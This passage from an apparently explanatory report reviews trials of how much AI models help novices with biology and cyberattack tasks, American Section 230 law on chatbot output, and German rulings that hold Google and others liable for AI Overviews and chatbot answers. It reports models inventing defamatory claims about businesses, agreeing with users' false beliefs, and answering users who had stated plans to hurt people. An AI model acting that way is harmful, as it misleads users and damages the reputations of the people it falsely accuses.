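But a model can also select badly. In the SUV experiment described earlier, people who relied on an AI tool did much worse on the difficult task than people who had links. A would-be attacker who trusts a wrong answer may make less progress than one who has to compare sources.

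Even if a user can find every fact online, the encouragement of a sympathetic conversation may make them more willing to act. The Oxford experiment, in which models trained to sound warm agreed more often with false beliefs, gives some reason for concern. Comparisons with web search based only on grading users' plans would miss this effect.

### Trials against the internet alone

The largest laboratory trial seems at first to support the claim that a model adds nothing. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups attempted tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group had only the internet, and the other also had the leading AI models, without their safety classifiers.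 Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%).

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real difference. The researchers had planned it assuming that about 40% of the AI group and 19% of the internet group would succeed. The AI group did get further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance.

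When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have hindered people slightly or helped them a lot. The models often suggested wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful source, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching.

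Models made a larger difference to work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Average accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and over 17% with models. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy with models was about three and a half times as high. Only some participants were in a randomised comparison, and the others alternated between working with and without models.

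The only set of tasks on which models did not improve scores was the one for which the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper. People with only the internet scored 0.58 and people with models scored 0.53, which is no real difference. Much of the models' advantage on the other tasks may therefore have come from leading novices to the right material. Search engines are meant to do this, but evidently they did not do it well enough for these novices. The result is shaky, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

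The UK's AI Security Institute reports an effect of similar size. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, non-experts using models were almost five times more likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus than those using only the internet. The institute also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, which is more worrying than Hong and colleagues' result. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), which compares the trials by Hong and by Zhang, suggests that models may help far more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

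In the Amazon study, 527 people with limited technical education wrote plans for imaginary attacks, using either a traditional search engine or an unreleased model. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. Depending on the field, they rated between 19% and 69% of the model-assisted plans as matching expert instruction. But the model improved plans enough to count as material uplift only for radiological weapons, not for chemical, biological or nuclear ones. A plan can therefore look expert even when the model added little to what a search would have provided.

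Amazon set a strict test, however. The improvement had to be statistically significant and equal at least a tenth of the scale, both when people wrote a new plan and when they revised an old one, so a smaller but real benefit would not have counted. Amazon then added safeguards against the radiological risk, and the model no longer crossed the threshold in follow-up tests.

A trial of computer attacks also found mostly small or uncertain effects. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, gave AI tools to half of 157 participants. For complete attacks, the differences between the groups were generally not statistically significant, and hardly anyone finished the harder ones. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. Novices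 benefited most on the first questions, and the researchers suggest that AI gave them some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue.

Together, these trials show that repeating public information can add risk, at least when the task is long and the user does not know where to start. They tested models from 2025, and current models are much more capable, so the null results may already be out of date.

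The trials also do not settle the cases in Las Vegas and Florida, where many of the questions had short answers. A model plausibly adds almost nothing when it supplies a single fact that anyone could look up in seconds. None of the trials could measure whether a model makes someone more willing to hurt people, because the participants were volunteers working on assigned tasks.

### Cause, duty and the comparison with a search engine

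Two hypothetical cases involving equally public information help separate the questions a court might ask. In the first, a user asks an assistant when the town library is busiest, and it replies that weekday afternoons usually are. In the second, the user writes that they are going to hurt people there, then asks the same question and gets the same reply.

Whether the answer caused the harm depends partly on what the user would have done without it. People who argue that the information was already public tend to assume that a user who could have found it would have found it. That is nearly always true of the library's busy hours, which the user would have looked up, but it can be far from true when finding the information would have taken months of laboratory work.

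Apart from the fact it supplied, the assistant might contribute to the harm by answering after the threat, because it treated the plan as normal and missed a chance to refuse or urge the user to get help. It would be hard to prove that this changed the outcome. Ayanian, in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, expects such negligence claims to depend on causation. He cites California decisions in which courts considered whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. One sentence about a library is unlikely to meet that test, but months of encouragement might.

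A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care to avoid harming others. Whether the company owed one depends largely on what harm it could foresee, and it matters little to that question whether the facts were available elsewhere. A user's threat gives the company a very clear warning, which the question alone does not. After the Las Vegas explosion, experts told the Las Vegas Review-Journal that ChatGPT cannot itself know that a question is dangerous, so its developers have to build in the safeguards.

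OpenAI also asked a federal court to dismiss Joshi's suit on the grounds that it had no way of knowing about Ikner's plan and no obligation to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If a user had stated the plan outright, OpenAI could hardly say that there had been no warning. It could still argue that a message to its software does not mean the company knew of the plan, since employees may not have read it. The two sides also disagree about whether the First Amendment protects OpenAI, as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports.

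The Florida case, as Joshi presents it, falls between the two library cases. She alleges that the signs formed a pattern: Ikner's interest in school shootings, his questions about guns and suicide, and a question on the day of the attack about what would happen after a shooting at his own university. Brown replies that someone afraid of school shootings might ask the same thing, and that ChatGPT may not have had access to the earlier conversations. Joshi points out that ChatGPT once recalled his recent conversion to Christianity, so it had some memory. But that does not show it could retrieve the more worrying exchanges, and a pattern is much easier to see after the attack than among hundreds of conversations about homework and hairstyles.

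For the library question alone, a search engine that gave the same facts would carry the same risk, although Section 230 may protect a search engine that links to other people's pages but not a company whose model wrote the answer. The threat makes the comparison less useful, because users seldom explain their plans to a traditional search engine, which only returns a list of links. An assistant receives the threat as part of a conversation and writes a reply to it.

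That difference comes from the design, so a company cannot remove it by calling the assistant a search tool. Google's AI Mode is part of a search engine, but users can tell it about a plan and then ask a follow-up question, as they can with ChatGPT. If AI Mode gave the library's busy hours after such a threat, Google could truthfully say the hours were public, but it would still have to explain why its system answered.

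## Section 230 and the line between finding and writing

A company that says the facts in an answer were already public is, in effect, saying they came from someone else. In an American court, Section 230 can make that a complete defence. Search engines have won with it for years because other people wrote what they displayed. The defence weakens as the model writes more of the answer itself, and courts have not yet decided exactly when it no longer applies.

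### The statute and its three-part test

The central sentence of Section 230 bars courts from treating the "provider or user of an interactive computer service" as the "publisher or speaker" of information that "another information content provider" supplied. An interactive computer service is, roughly, anything that gives many users access to a server, which includes search engines, social networks and very probably chatbots.

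Courts have turned the sentence into a three-part test. Section 230 protects a company if:

1. the company provides or uses an interactive computer service;
2. someone else provided the information at issue; and
3. the claim would treat the company as the publisher or speaker of that information.

Lawsuits over AI answers are most likely to depend on who provided the information. Some plaintiffs, such as the mother in Garcia v. Character Technologies, also challenge the product's design, which can take a claim outside Section 230 for a different reason.

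*Section 230 of the U.S. Communications Decency Act* (1996) defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information". Because of the words "in part", the same text can have more than one provider. A company that helped to create a false statement can't claim Section 230's protection by showing that somebody else did most of the work. But if every small contribution counted, a website would lose its protection by correcting a spelling mistake, so courts had to decide which contributions matter.

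### Material contribution and neutral tools

The leading answer comes from a 2008 decision about Roommates.com, a website for people looking for shared housing. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* explains that people had to disclose protected characteristics in a drop-down menu to use the site. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that the site had helped create discriminatory content by doing so and was not immune from liability for it. The site was still immune for what users wrote in a blank comments box, where they could write whatever they liked.

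Under this decision, a website helps to develop unlawful content only if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. The court gave the example of editing a message that says someone did not steal a painting. An editor who shortens the message stays immune, but one who deletes the word "not" makes it libelous and loses immunity.

The court also protected neutral tools, which work the same way whether the user's purpose is lawful or not. If someone types "white roommate" into an ordinary search engine, it has not contributed to the discrimination. The court added that judges should favour immunity in close cases, because websites could otherwise face "death by ten thousand duck-bites" from lawsuits they would eventually win.

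### How search engines won

Colin O'Kroley searched for his name on Google and found the words "indecency with a child" just before the name of a court case he had been in. He had never been in a case of that kind. A service that summarises Texas court opinions had listed his case straight after one about child indecency, and Google's preview ran the two together with only an ellipsis between them. Anyone who clicked the link could see that the cases were unrelated. O'Kroley sued Google and others for $19.2 trillion.

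Google won *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016). Judge Sutton wrote that Google had removed some spaces, changed the font and kept the result up after O'Kroley complained, and that all of this was part of a publisher's ordinary editorial work. The same court had earlier held that "developing" content does not include "the functions of an ordinary search engine". That holding protects what a search engine ordinarily does, and a company could not extend it to newly written text just by putting the text on a search page.

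O'Kroley's best argument was that the ellipsis linked him to a crime he had not committed. The court rejected this argument because the ellipsis was already in the Texas service's preview, so it did not have to decide how it would have ruled if Google's software had joined the two cases. A language model that read the same page and wrote that O'Kroley had been tried for child indecency would have made the link itself.

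Marshall's Locksmith v. Google comes closer to an AI answer. Fourteen locksmith companies accused Google, Microsoft and Yahoo of filling their results with "scam" locksmiths to sell more advertising, according to Chief Judge Garland's opinion (2019). The search engines had taken addresses and area codes from the scammers' websites and turned them into pinpoints on a map. Justia's *Marshall's Locksmith Service v. Google, LLC* (2019) notes that the two sides agreed on the first and third parts of the test. They disagreed about whether the pinpoints were still other people's information.

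The court held that they were. According to LexBlog's account of the decision, the search engines had only "translated" locations into another format, even where the original description was vague. Their algorithms also treated honest and scam locksmiths alike, by the same account. The judges added that immunity "is not limitless".

The company's software drew those pinpoints, not the locksmiths, so a company can be immune for something its own software produced. But a mapping program has few options when it turns an area code into a pinpoint, whereas a model can turn one web page into any number of different sentences. The model can also add claims that are not on the page, as Xu and colleagues found in Google's AI Overviews.

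### Does an AI answer only rearrange other people's information?

The argument for protecting AI answers starts with the statute's definition of interactive computer services, which includes providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", or "organize, reorganize, or translate" it. An AI Overview fits this description fairly well because it selects passages from several pages and condenses them, much as a snippet condenses one page. Even a chatbot without search was trained on other people's writing and produces text only when a user prompts it. Jess Miers, now a law professor at the University of Akron, argued in 2023 that Section 230 should protect ChatGPT.

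Miers now takes a different view. *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (Brown, 2026) quotes her as arguing that chatbots do more than remix other people's content. In her view, they produce speech that reflects their developers' editorial choices, so the developers at least partly create it and Section 230 does not protect them.

The statutory list describes the software that a protected service may offer, which helps a company with the first part of the test. It does not establish that someone else provided the words in the output, because a company can run a service that digests content and still be the author of a particular sentence.

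Justice Neil Gorsuch used the same list to suggest a limit during the February 2023 oral argument in Gonzalez v. Google, a case about YouTube's recommendations. He said that AI could write poetry and polemics, which went beyond picking, choosing, analysing or digesting content and would not be protected. But he offered this as an assumption while questioning a lawyer, and the Supreme Court decided the case without ruling on Section 230. His remark also doesn't settle the harder case of a summary of three web pages, which is much closer to digesting than a poem is.

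Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, who wrote Section 230, have both opposed extending it to chatbots, according to Brown Political Review's *Section 230 Is Not Fit for AI*. Cox told the Washington Post in 2023 that if someone disputes the legality of a text ChatGPT has written, Section 230 "will not be a defense". Comments made 27 years after the law passed do not bind judges, who interpret its text. Still, Cox and Wyden have usually defended a broad reading of the law, so their opposition to covering chatbots is more telling.

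The law professor Eugene Volokh objected in 2023 that if Section 230 protected a chatbot's invented libel, it would "completely cut off any recourse for the libeled person, against anyone". Gray and Block make a similar point about garbled answers. The objection is much weaker when the model accurately repeats a false article, because the victim can then sue the article's author.

The user's role complicates liability further. The law professor Eric Goldman has suggested that courts might treat the model and the user as joint creators, a status without clear precedent. Miers thinks it is hard to justify holding a company liable when it took reasonable precautions and a user deliberately got around them. She wants a new immunity written for generative AI, which implies that Section 230 does not fit it.

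### One false report, four outputs

Suppose a blogger wrongly reports that a firm called Harlow Roofing lost its licence in 2024 for using unsafe materials. The firm and the report are invented. A user asks a search tool whether the firm is any good, and the tool could respond in four ways:

| What the tool shows | Who supplied the false claim | Does Section 230 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| A link to the blog post under its own headline | The blogger | Yes |
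| The key sentence of the post, word for word, with a link | The blogger | Very probably |
| "Harlow Roofing lost its licence in 2024 over unsafe materials", in the model's own words | The blogger supplied the claim and the model wrote the sentence | Contested |
| "Harlow Roofing's owner went to prison for fraud", which no source reports | The model | Probably not |

O'Kroley covers the link directly and the quotation almost as directly, because Google was immune for reproducing text as well as for pointing to it. But if the model chooses where to cut a quotation, it can change the meaning. If the blogger had written that a rival "falsely claims" that the firm lost its licence, and the model quoted only "the firm lost its licence", the model would have done the same as the editor who deleted "not".

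The faithful summary is the hardest case. The company would argue that the accusation makes the sentence unlawful and that it came entirely from the blogger. It would say the model made no material contribution, because rewording the accusation added nothing to the harm. The roofing firm would answer that the model wrote the sentence, and that being responsible "in part" is enough under the statute.

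A ruling about LiveRamp, which allegedly sold files on people to other companies, supports the roofing firm. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that the court treated LiveRamp as a content provider because it was partly responsible for creating or developing the files. Goldman dislikes the court's reasoning that a company loses immunity by "shaping" content, and his objection has some merit, since almost any editing shapes content. *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, warns that even a summary of user reviews may count as new content.

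The company has the better argument on material contribution, but only if the summary is faithful. Models often make a claim sound more certain than its source did. If the blogger wrote "I heard from a neighbour that Harlow lost its licence" and the model stated it as fact, the model would have turned a rumour into an accusation. The Overview that presented a joke about eating rocks as real advice had a similar fault.

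For the invented prison sentence, the company could argue that the user asked leading questions or that the claim somehow derives from the model's training data, but it still could not identify another person who provided the claim. Its position is no better if the model answered without searching and the claim merely happens to resemble something on the web.

### Bouck v. Meta and the scam advertisements

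The most important ruling so far on generative AI and Section 230, Bouck v. Meta, concerns advertisements rather than a chatbot. The plaintiffs had clicked on Facebook and Instagram ads that promoted investment groups and sometimes appeared to feature well-known financial figures. The ads led to WhatsApp groups, where scammers persuaded the plaintiffs to buy shares in a Chinese education company that became nearly worthless.

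The plaintiffs argued that Meta helped make the ads through three of its advertising tools. One chose the images, layout and placement that Meta predicted would perform best. Another mixed the advertiser's own images, text and video into new combinations. The third, Advantage+ Creative, used generative AI to write new text and alter images. The plaintiffs said the scammers used these tools to produce at least 86 versions of ads featuring a Bank of America strategist, Savita Subramanian.

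On 24 March 2026, Chief Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal court for Northern California refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reproduces much of the order. Meta argued that its tools were neutral and that the scammers had supplied all the unlawful content. Seeborg responded by citing an experiment in which a Reuters journalist asked Advantage+ Creative for an ad offering 10% weekly returns. The tool added lines of its own, including a promise of steady weekly income from a "proven system". Seeborg reasoned that the tool would not have written them without the scammers' inspiration, "but that language is still the creation of Meta".

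This reasoning could apply well beyond advertising, because a chatbot user also supplies an idea that the model develops in new words. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, offers one reading of the decision, under which Section 230 would not cover anything new that a model writes but could still cover material it copies word for word from its index or from the user.

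On the same day, the same judge dismissed a complaint over a similar scam under Section 230, though he allowed the plaintiffs to amend it. The plaintiffs in *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), heard in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, were investment advisers and other financial professionals whose likenesses had been used in the ads. They argued mainly that Meta's algorithms had spread the ads. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk* quotes Seeborg's view that such amplification amounts to "nothing more than an averment of facilitation". His two rulings treated helping a fraud reach more people as protected, unlike allegedly helping to write it.

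Bouck is a weaker precedent than this contrast suggests. Seeborg ruled at the pleading stage, where a judge assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true and asks only whether they could support a claim. Nobody had proved that Meta's AI wrote any of the ads the plaintiffs saw. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) adds that the decision does not bind other courts.

Seeborg also relied on Forrest v. Meta, a 2024 decision in which another judge found that optimising an ad's appearance could be enough for Meta to lose immunity. If improving an ad's layout can have that effect, the line is not really between finding and writing. *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026), on Tushnet's blog, remarks that the court reached its result "relatively easily" and that the case should worry many corporate boards.

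The March order allowed claims for negligence, unjust enrichment, and aiding and abetting fraud to continue. To show that Meta knew about the fraud, the plaintiffs relied partly on its review of ads before publication. Meta replied that the review was mostly automated. Seeborg was not persuaded, because Meta had chosen to automate it and the ads were absurd on their face.

An AI company may face the same problem if a user tells its chatbot about a planned crime and no employee reads the message. Goldman thinks the judge dealt too quickly in this part of the order with the question of when a machine "knows" something, and Tushnet points out that the reasoning penalises Meta for having an automated review rather than none.

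Meta won in the end, when Seeborg dismissed Bouck on 11 June 2026 under a 1998 law that stops investors from bringing certain securities fraud cases under state law. The plaintiffs had got past Section 230 by arguing that Meta helped to make the false statements, but that made their case one about false statements in the sale of shares, which the 1998 law covers. In July another judge in the same district dismissed two similar suits, Daigneau and Irving, for the same reason. The groups that sued Roommates.com also overcame Section 230 and then lost, because the Ninth Circuit decided that the housing law did not cover the choice of a roommate.

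A company that loses immunity is therefore not automatically liable. But the securities law that protected Meta would not help a company whose chatbot libelled a roofer or gave a patient bad advice.

### Where the courts stand

By February 2026, no court had explicitly extended Section 230 to the output of generative AI, according to the Daily Journal. Crowell & Moring still described the question in August as one that courts had yet to settle. The decisions nearest to it depend on what the software did:

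- **Moderating posts.** In Ryan v. X Corp. (2024), a court in the same Californian district held that using AI to moderate content does not cost a website its protection.
- **Recommending posts.** Most courts have protected algorithms that choose what to show. In Anderson v. TikTok (2024), however, the Third Circuit allowed a claim over a dangerous video that TikTok's algorithm had recommended to a child.
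- **Writing or altering content.** Forrest and Bouck went against Meta at an early stage, but neither judge set a fixed rule for how much the company's tools had to contribute.

Anderson matters to AI search because an AI answer involves choosing as well as writing. If other courts followed it, even a product that only quoted its sources might lose protection for selecting which passage to show a particular user.

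A ruling of 10 August 2026 made Section 230 less useful to every company in the Ninth Circuit, including most of the large AI developers. Meta and TikTok wanted to appeal immediately after a trial judge refused to dismiss parts of the lawsuits over social media addiction, but the Ninth Circuit held that they could not. In *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (FindLaw), the court describes Section 230 as a defence to liability rather than a right not to face a lawsuit. A company that loses a Section 230 argument early in a case must normally wait until the case ends to appeal.

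In an article on Masnick and Beadon's *section 230* page at the technology site Techdirt, Mike Masnick argues that this removes the most valuable part of the law. Early dismissal matters because a long lawsuit can ruin a small website even if the site would win. EFF, a digital rights group, expects services to remove lawful speech when someone threatens to sue. Both are defending sites that carry other people's posts, and their concerns apply less clearly to text that a company's own model wrote. Trial judges can still dismiss weak cases early, as Seeborg did in Suddeth.

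### Why chatbot companies seldom rely on it

AI companies have mostly fought these lawsuits on grounds other than Section 230. In Walters v. OpenAI, a libel case, OpenAI argued that the user knew ChatGPT's statements were false and that its terms warned of errors (Ballard Spahr, 2024). Google's unsuccessful attempt to end Robby Starbuck's libel suit rested on ordinary defamation law (Claims Journal, 2026). OpenAI bases its defence in the Florida State case on knowledge and duty, Law360 reports.

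Someone interviewed by Fortune (2025) pointed out that Character.AI had not raised Section 230 in the lawsuit against it, and took this as a sign that companies doubt the defence would work. Companies may also have tactical reasons not to raise it. A company that raised it and lost would set a precedent against the whole industry. A company might also want to argue that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as the company's own expression, which is awkward to combine with claiming that somebody else provided it.

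Courts may yet test the defence properly. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI over psychological harm, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In another suit, three teenagers from Tennessee allege that xAI's Grok turned photos of them into sexual abuse material. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, sees it as a possible test of Section 230. xAI could argue that users supplied the photos and the requests. But if the original photos were innocent, as the complaint implies, Grok added what made the images unlawful, which looks like a material contribution.

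### Bills to exclude AI

Congress could settle the matter by changing the statute. In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have excluded generative AI from the law's protection. That December, Senator Ted Cruz blocked an attempt to pass it without a vote, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

Brown opposes a blanket exclusion, though she accepts that Section 230 may not protect AI companies in most cases. Responsibility can depend on the type of product, what the user asked for and which safeguards the developer built, and she would leave these differences to the courts. She also fears that small companies would withdraw useful tools rather than take the legal risk.

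The 2023 bill applied to claims involving the "use or provision" of generative AI, wording that might have covered a search tool whose model only chose which sentence to quote. A narrower bill could remove Section 230 protection from text that a model composes and keep it for quotations and links, but it would still need a rule for faithful summaries.

Even a complete exclusion would leave companies with other defences. Brannon and Holmes (2024) explain in *Section 230*, a report for Congress, that the First Amendment might block some claims over decisions to carry or remove other people's speech, though it probably protects less than Section 230 does.

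### A reason to quote more and compose less

If Section 230 protects quotations but not sentences the model writes, a company can reduce its legal risk by having the model write less. Crowell & Moring advise clients to keep AI features close to organising users' writing, to separate hosting from generating, and to label AI output. A search tool that followed this advice might answer the question about Harlow Roofing with three quoted passages and their links instead of a paragraph.

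A model that only quotes cannot invent a prison sentence, provided that the software checks the quotations against the pages. Readers would also see each source's own wording, including any doubts it expressed. But they would have to reconcile the sources themselves, and many people use AI answers to avoid that work. Quotation also doesn't correct a source that is wrong. The model would repeat the false post about the roofer word for word, and the company would be better protected than if its model had made a small mistake in an otherwise fair summary.

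A company whose model compares sources, corrects an outdated figure or explains a medical leaflet in plain words now takes on more legal risk than one whose model copies the leaflet. Congress passed Section 230 partly to remove a similar problem. Courts had punished services that removed some harmful posts but missed others, which gave services a reason not to moderate at all.

Quoting sources may help a tool qualify for Section 230 protection, but Section 230 has no effect on intellectual property law. A tool that quotes long passages may face copyright claims from the publishers it quotes, and paraphrase is usually safer in that respect. The likely compromise is short quotations with a little connecting text, similar to the featured snippets Google showed before it had AI Overviews. An assistant or a companion can hardly work this way, because few people would confide in a chatbot that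 replies only with quotations. The companies that sell such products therefore have less to gain from Section 230, whatever they call them.

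## False statements: whose words, and who would believe them

A company that cannot rely on Section 230 may still defeat a claim over a false statement by arguing that the words were not its own, or that no reasonable reader would have taken them as fact. German courts, which have no Section 230 to apply, have dealt most fully with the first argument, and most have rejected it. American courts have said more about the second, but their decisions have also depended on what the company knew and how far the case had progressed.

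### The publishers and the scam

The most detailed ruling so far came from Munich Regional Court I (2026) on 28 May 2026, in case 26 O 869/26. The claimants were a Munich publishing house, which runs the online shop Verlagshaus24, and a subsidiary that publishes books and magazines on technology and history.

On 20 January 2026 someone searched Google for the shop's name and "Betrugsmasche" (German for "scam"), which Google's autocomplete suggests. The AI Overview began with "yes" and described Verlagshaus24 as known for dubious business practices. It listed subscription traps, unreachable customer service and frequent name changes, and advised readers not to pay unjustified bills. An Overview six days later also listed invoices for "premium gold packages" after phone calls that many customers could not remember.

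Google's system had apparently confused the publishers with other companies. Both Overviews cited a law firm's warning that did not mention the publishers. The publishers' lawyers complained on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. Eight days later a search still produced a similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later Overviews included a note not to confuse Verlagshaus24 with the dubious company.

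The court granted a preliminary injunction, a fast order issued before any full trial. It forbids Google to repeat most of the claims, and Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Correcting the text was not enough to avoid the injunction, because Google had not signed a binding promise and could not rule out that its algorithms would bring the old claims back.

### Why the court treated the answer as Google's own

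German law separates those who cause an infringement directly from those who only contribute to someone else's. A search engine that lists links normally belongs to the second group and has to act only when it learns of an obvious violation. Google argued that it was only a contributor because it was displaying other people's information, but the court held it directly responsible. Direct responsibility does not require fault, so the publishers did not have to prove that Google had been careless.

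The court held Google responsible for the Overview's claims partly because of how the Overview was written. It opened by answering "yes", sorted its accusations under its own headings and ended with advice on what to do, a structure none of the linked pages had. The court gave more weight to the Overview's new claims. No linked page connected the publishers with the other companies or accused them of often changing their names. Google had to answer for these claims because it had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms.

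The marketing news site PPC Land counts the victims' lack of another remedy as a third ground. The publishers could not sue the cited websites, because those websites had never accused them of anything. If Google had to remove only obvious violations, the publishers might have had no remedy at all. The court, however, gave this as a reason for denying AI Overviews the protection that links enjoy. That is a better use of the point, because the lack of anyone else to sue does not prove that Google wrote a sentence, but it is a good reason not to treat Google as an intermediary once a court has found that Google wrote it.

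Because the court stressed the invented connection, one could read the ruling as covering only claims that no source makes, but another passage supports a broader reading. Some of the accusations, such as that the publishers ignored letters, may have come from customer reviews. The court held that Google had made these its own too, by using them to build new statements that did not appear word for word in the reviews. Google then had to show that the accusations were true, and a few reviews by unknown customers were not enough. On this reasoning, even a faithful summary of the blogger's false report about Harlow Roofing, the invented firm from the previous section, could count as Google's statement.

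### Why the older search rulings did not apply

Google relied on two decisions of the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. In 2018 the court held that nobody could reasonably expect a search engine to check every page before listing it. The search engine has no contact with the people who wrote the pages, and without search engines the internet would be practically unusable. The 2013 decision concerned autocomplete suggestions. Google's own program produced them, so Google was responsible for them in principle, but it had to act only once it knew of a possible violation.

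The Munich judges accepted both decisions but found that an AI Overview differs from what those decisions covered. Google can compare an Overview with the pages behind it without contacting anyone. People don't need an Overview to use the internet, because a list of links already makes the mass of data manageable. An Overview also supplies an answer, unlike autocomplete, which suggests a question.

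The publishers had complained, so the court left open whether Google has to check an Overview before anyone complains. But it refused to limit the duty to obvious errors. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's analysis that criticizes the ruling, suggests that this duty may matter more to search companies than the finding on authorship. A company would need staff or software to compare each disputed answer with its sources. That check would have exposed the invented connection in this case, but it would do less to help someone falsely accused by a source, because the answer would match the source.

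### What the publishers lost

The publishers failed on two of their claims. The first concerned the allegation that they worked with a particular debt collection agency. The court did not consider this damaging enough to make Google prove it, so the publishers had to disprove it. Their evidence did not address the point.

The second was that they sold subscriptions in a dubious way and ran debt collection. According to the court, neither Overview contained this statement, and at most it was a conclusion readers might draw. But the last line of the first Overview, as the judgment reproduces it, warns in almost the same words of a known scheme that does both. The court may have overlooked it. Each publisher has to pay a tenth of the court costs, and Google pays the rest.

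The court also classed the main accusation, that the publishers were known for dubious practices, as an opinion. German law protects even harsh or badly argued opinions, but Google lost on this point because the opinion rested on the false connection with the other companies. The judges also gave Google's freedom of expression less weight because an algorithm had produced the opinion and it did not express anyone's conviction. An American company defending a chatbot's output as the company's own speech would have to overcome a similar objection.

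Google has announced that it will appeal. According to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview content*, the company says the case concerns "specific and narrow errors", not how AI Overviews work in general. This argument applies to the part of the ruling about invented claims, but it is a weaker reply to the part about wording and structure, because nearly every Overview is written in the model's own words.

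### Frankfurt, Hamburg, Hamm and Berlin

A Frankfurt court had considered a closely related issue on 10 September 2025, in a surgeon's case against Google. According to PPC Land, the court accepted in principle that a false AI Overview could unlawfully obstruct a business, but it dismissed the claim because the Overview in this case was not false.

Two weeks later a Hamburg court issued an injunction over a claim by Grok, xAI's chatbot, that taxpayers' money financed the campaign organisation Campact. According to heise online's *LG Hamburg*, xAI must now ensure that Grok no longer makes this claim. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* explains that Grok's account had published it on the social network X, where Campact and everyone else could read it.

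The case before the Higher Regional Court of Hamm involved a chatbot on a beauty clinic's website. In April 2025 someone asked it whether the clinic's two managing directors, known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot said yes and offered an appointment. Neither doctor had that qualification. In two further answers, the chatbot gave them specialist titles that do not exist in Germany.

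A consumer association sued for misleading advertising. The clinic replied that the chatbot worked autonomously, that an outside firm had built it, and that its training material contained no false claims about the doctors. On 12 May 2026 the court held that the answers were the clinic's own commercial conduct. It considered the chatbot a technical tool that the clinic controlled well enough. The clinic had demonstrated that control after the complaint by having the chatbot reprogrammed with a new instruction and a filter that blocked the German word for a medical specialist.

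The clinic had also cited the autocomplete decision, but the court said that it concerned a different kind of liability and that the clinic would have lost under it anyway. Patients were bound to ask about the doctors' qualifications, so the clinic should have tested the chatbot on such questions before launching it. The court did not decide what would happen if a user provoked a false answer with a leading question.

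The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the judgment as not yet final in June 2026. Vetrugno argues in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the four courts, although they applied different laws, are converging on the principle that a company is responsible for what a generative system writes when it puts that system between itself and the public.

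A fifth court has ruled the other way. On 1 June 2026, four days after the Munich ruling, Berlin Regional Court II (2026) rejected a perfume company's trade mark claim. When users asked for cheap imitations of the company's perfumes, the AI Overview and AI Mode had listed some, with links to the sellers. The company argued that the search engine was using its trade marks. Under European law, a search engine does so only if it uses them in its own commercial communication, and the court held that it had not. In the court's view, a reasonably attentive user sees an AI Overview as a new format for search results and does not expect the search company to write content of its own.

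The two courts answered different questions. A reader can know that Google has no interest in selling imitation perfume and still believe what the Overview says about a publisher. The facts also differed. In the Berlin case the linked websites did compare the perfumes, while in the Munich case no source had connected the publishers with the scam. But the judges also disagreed about how the product works. The Berlin court said that the content depends exclusively on which third-party information fits the query. This is hard to reconcile with the Munich case, or with the unsupported claims that Xu and colleagues found in AI Overviews.

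Grünecker prefers the Berlin view. It warns that a company responsible for every generated sentence might suppress too much, including true and useful criticism of businesses. This is a real risk when the company has to prove that an accusation is true. A search engine can protect itself by dropping every complaint about a publisher's customer service, but then the next customer won't see those complaints.

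### A journalist who knew better

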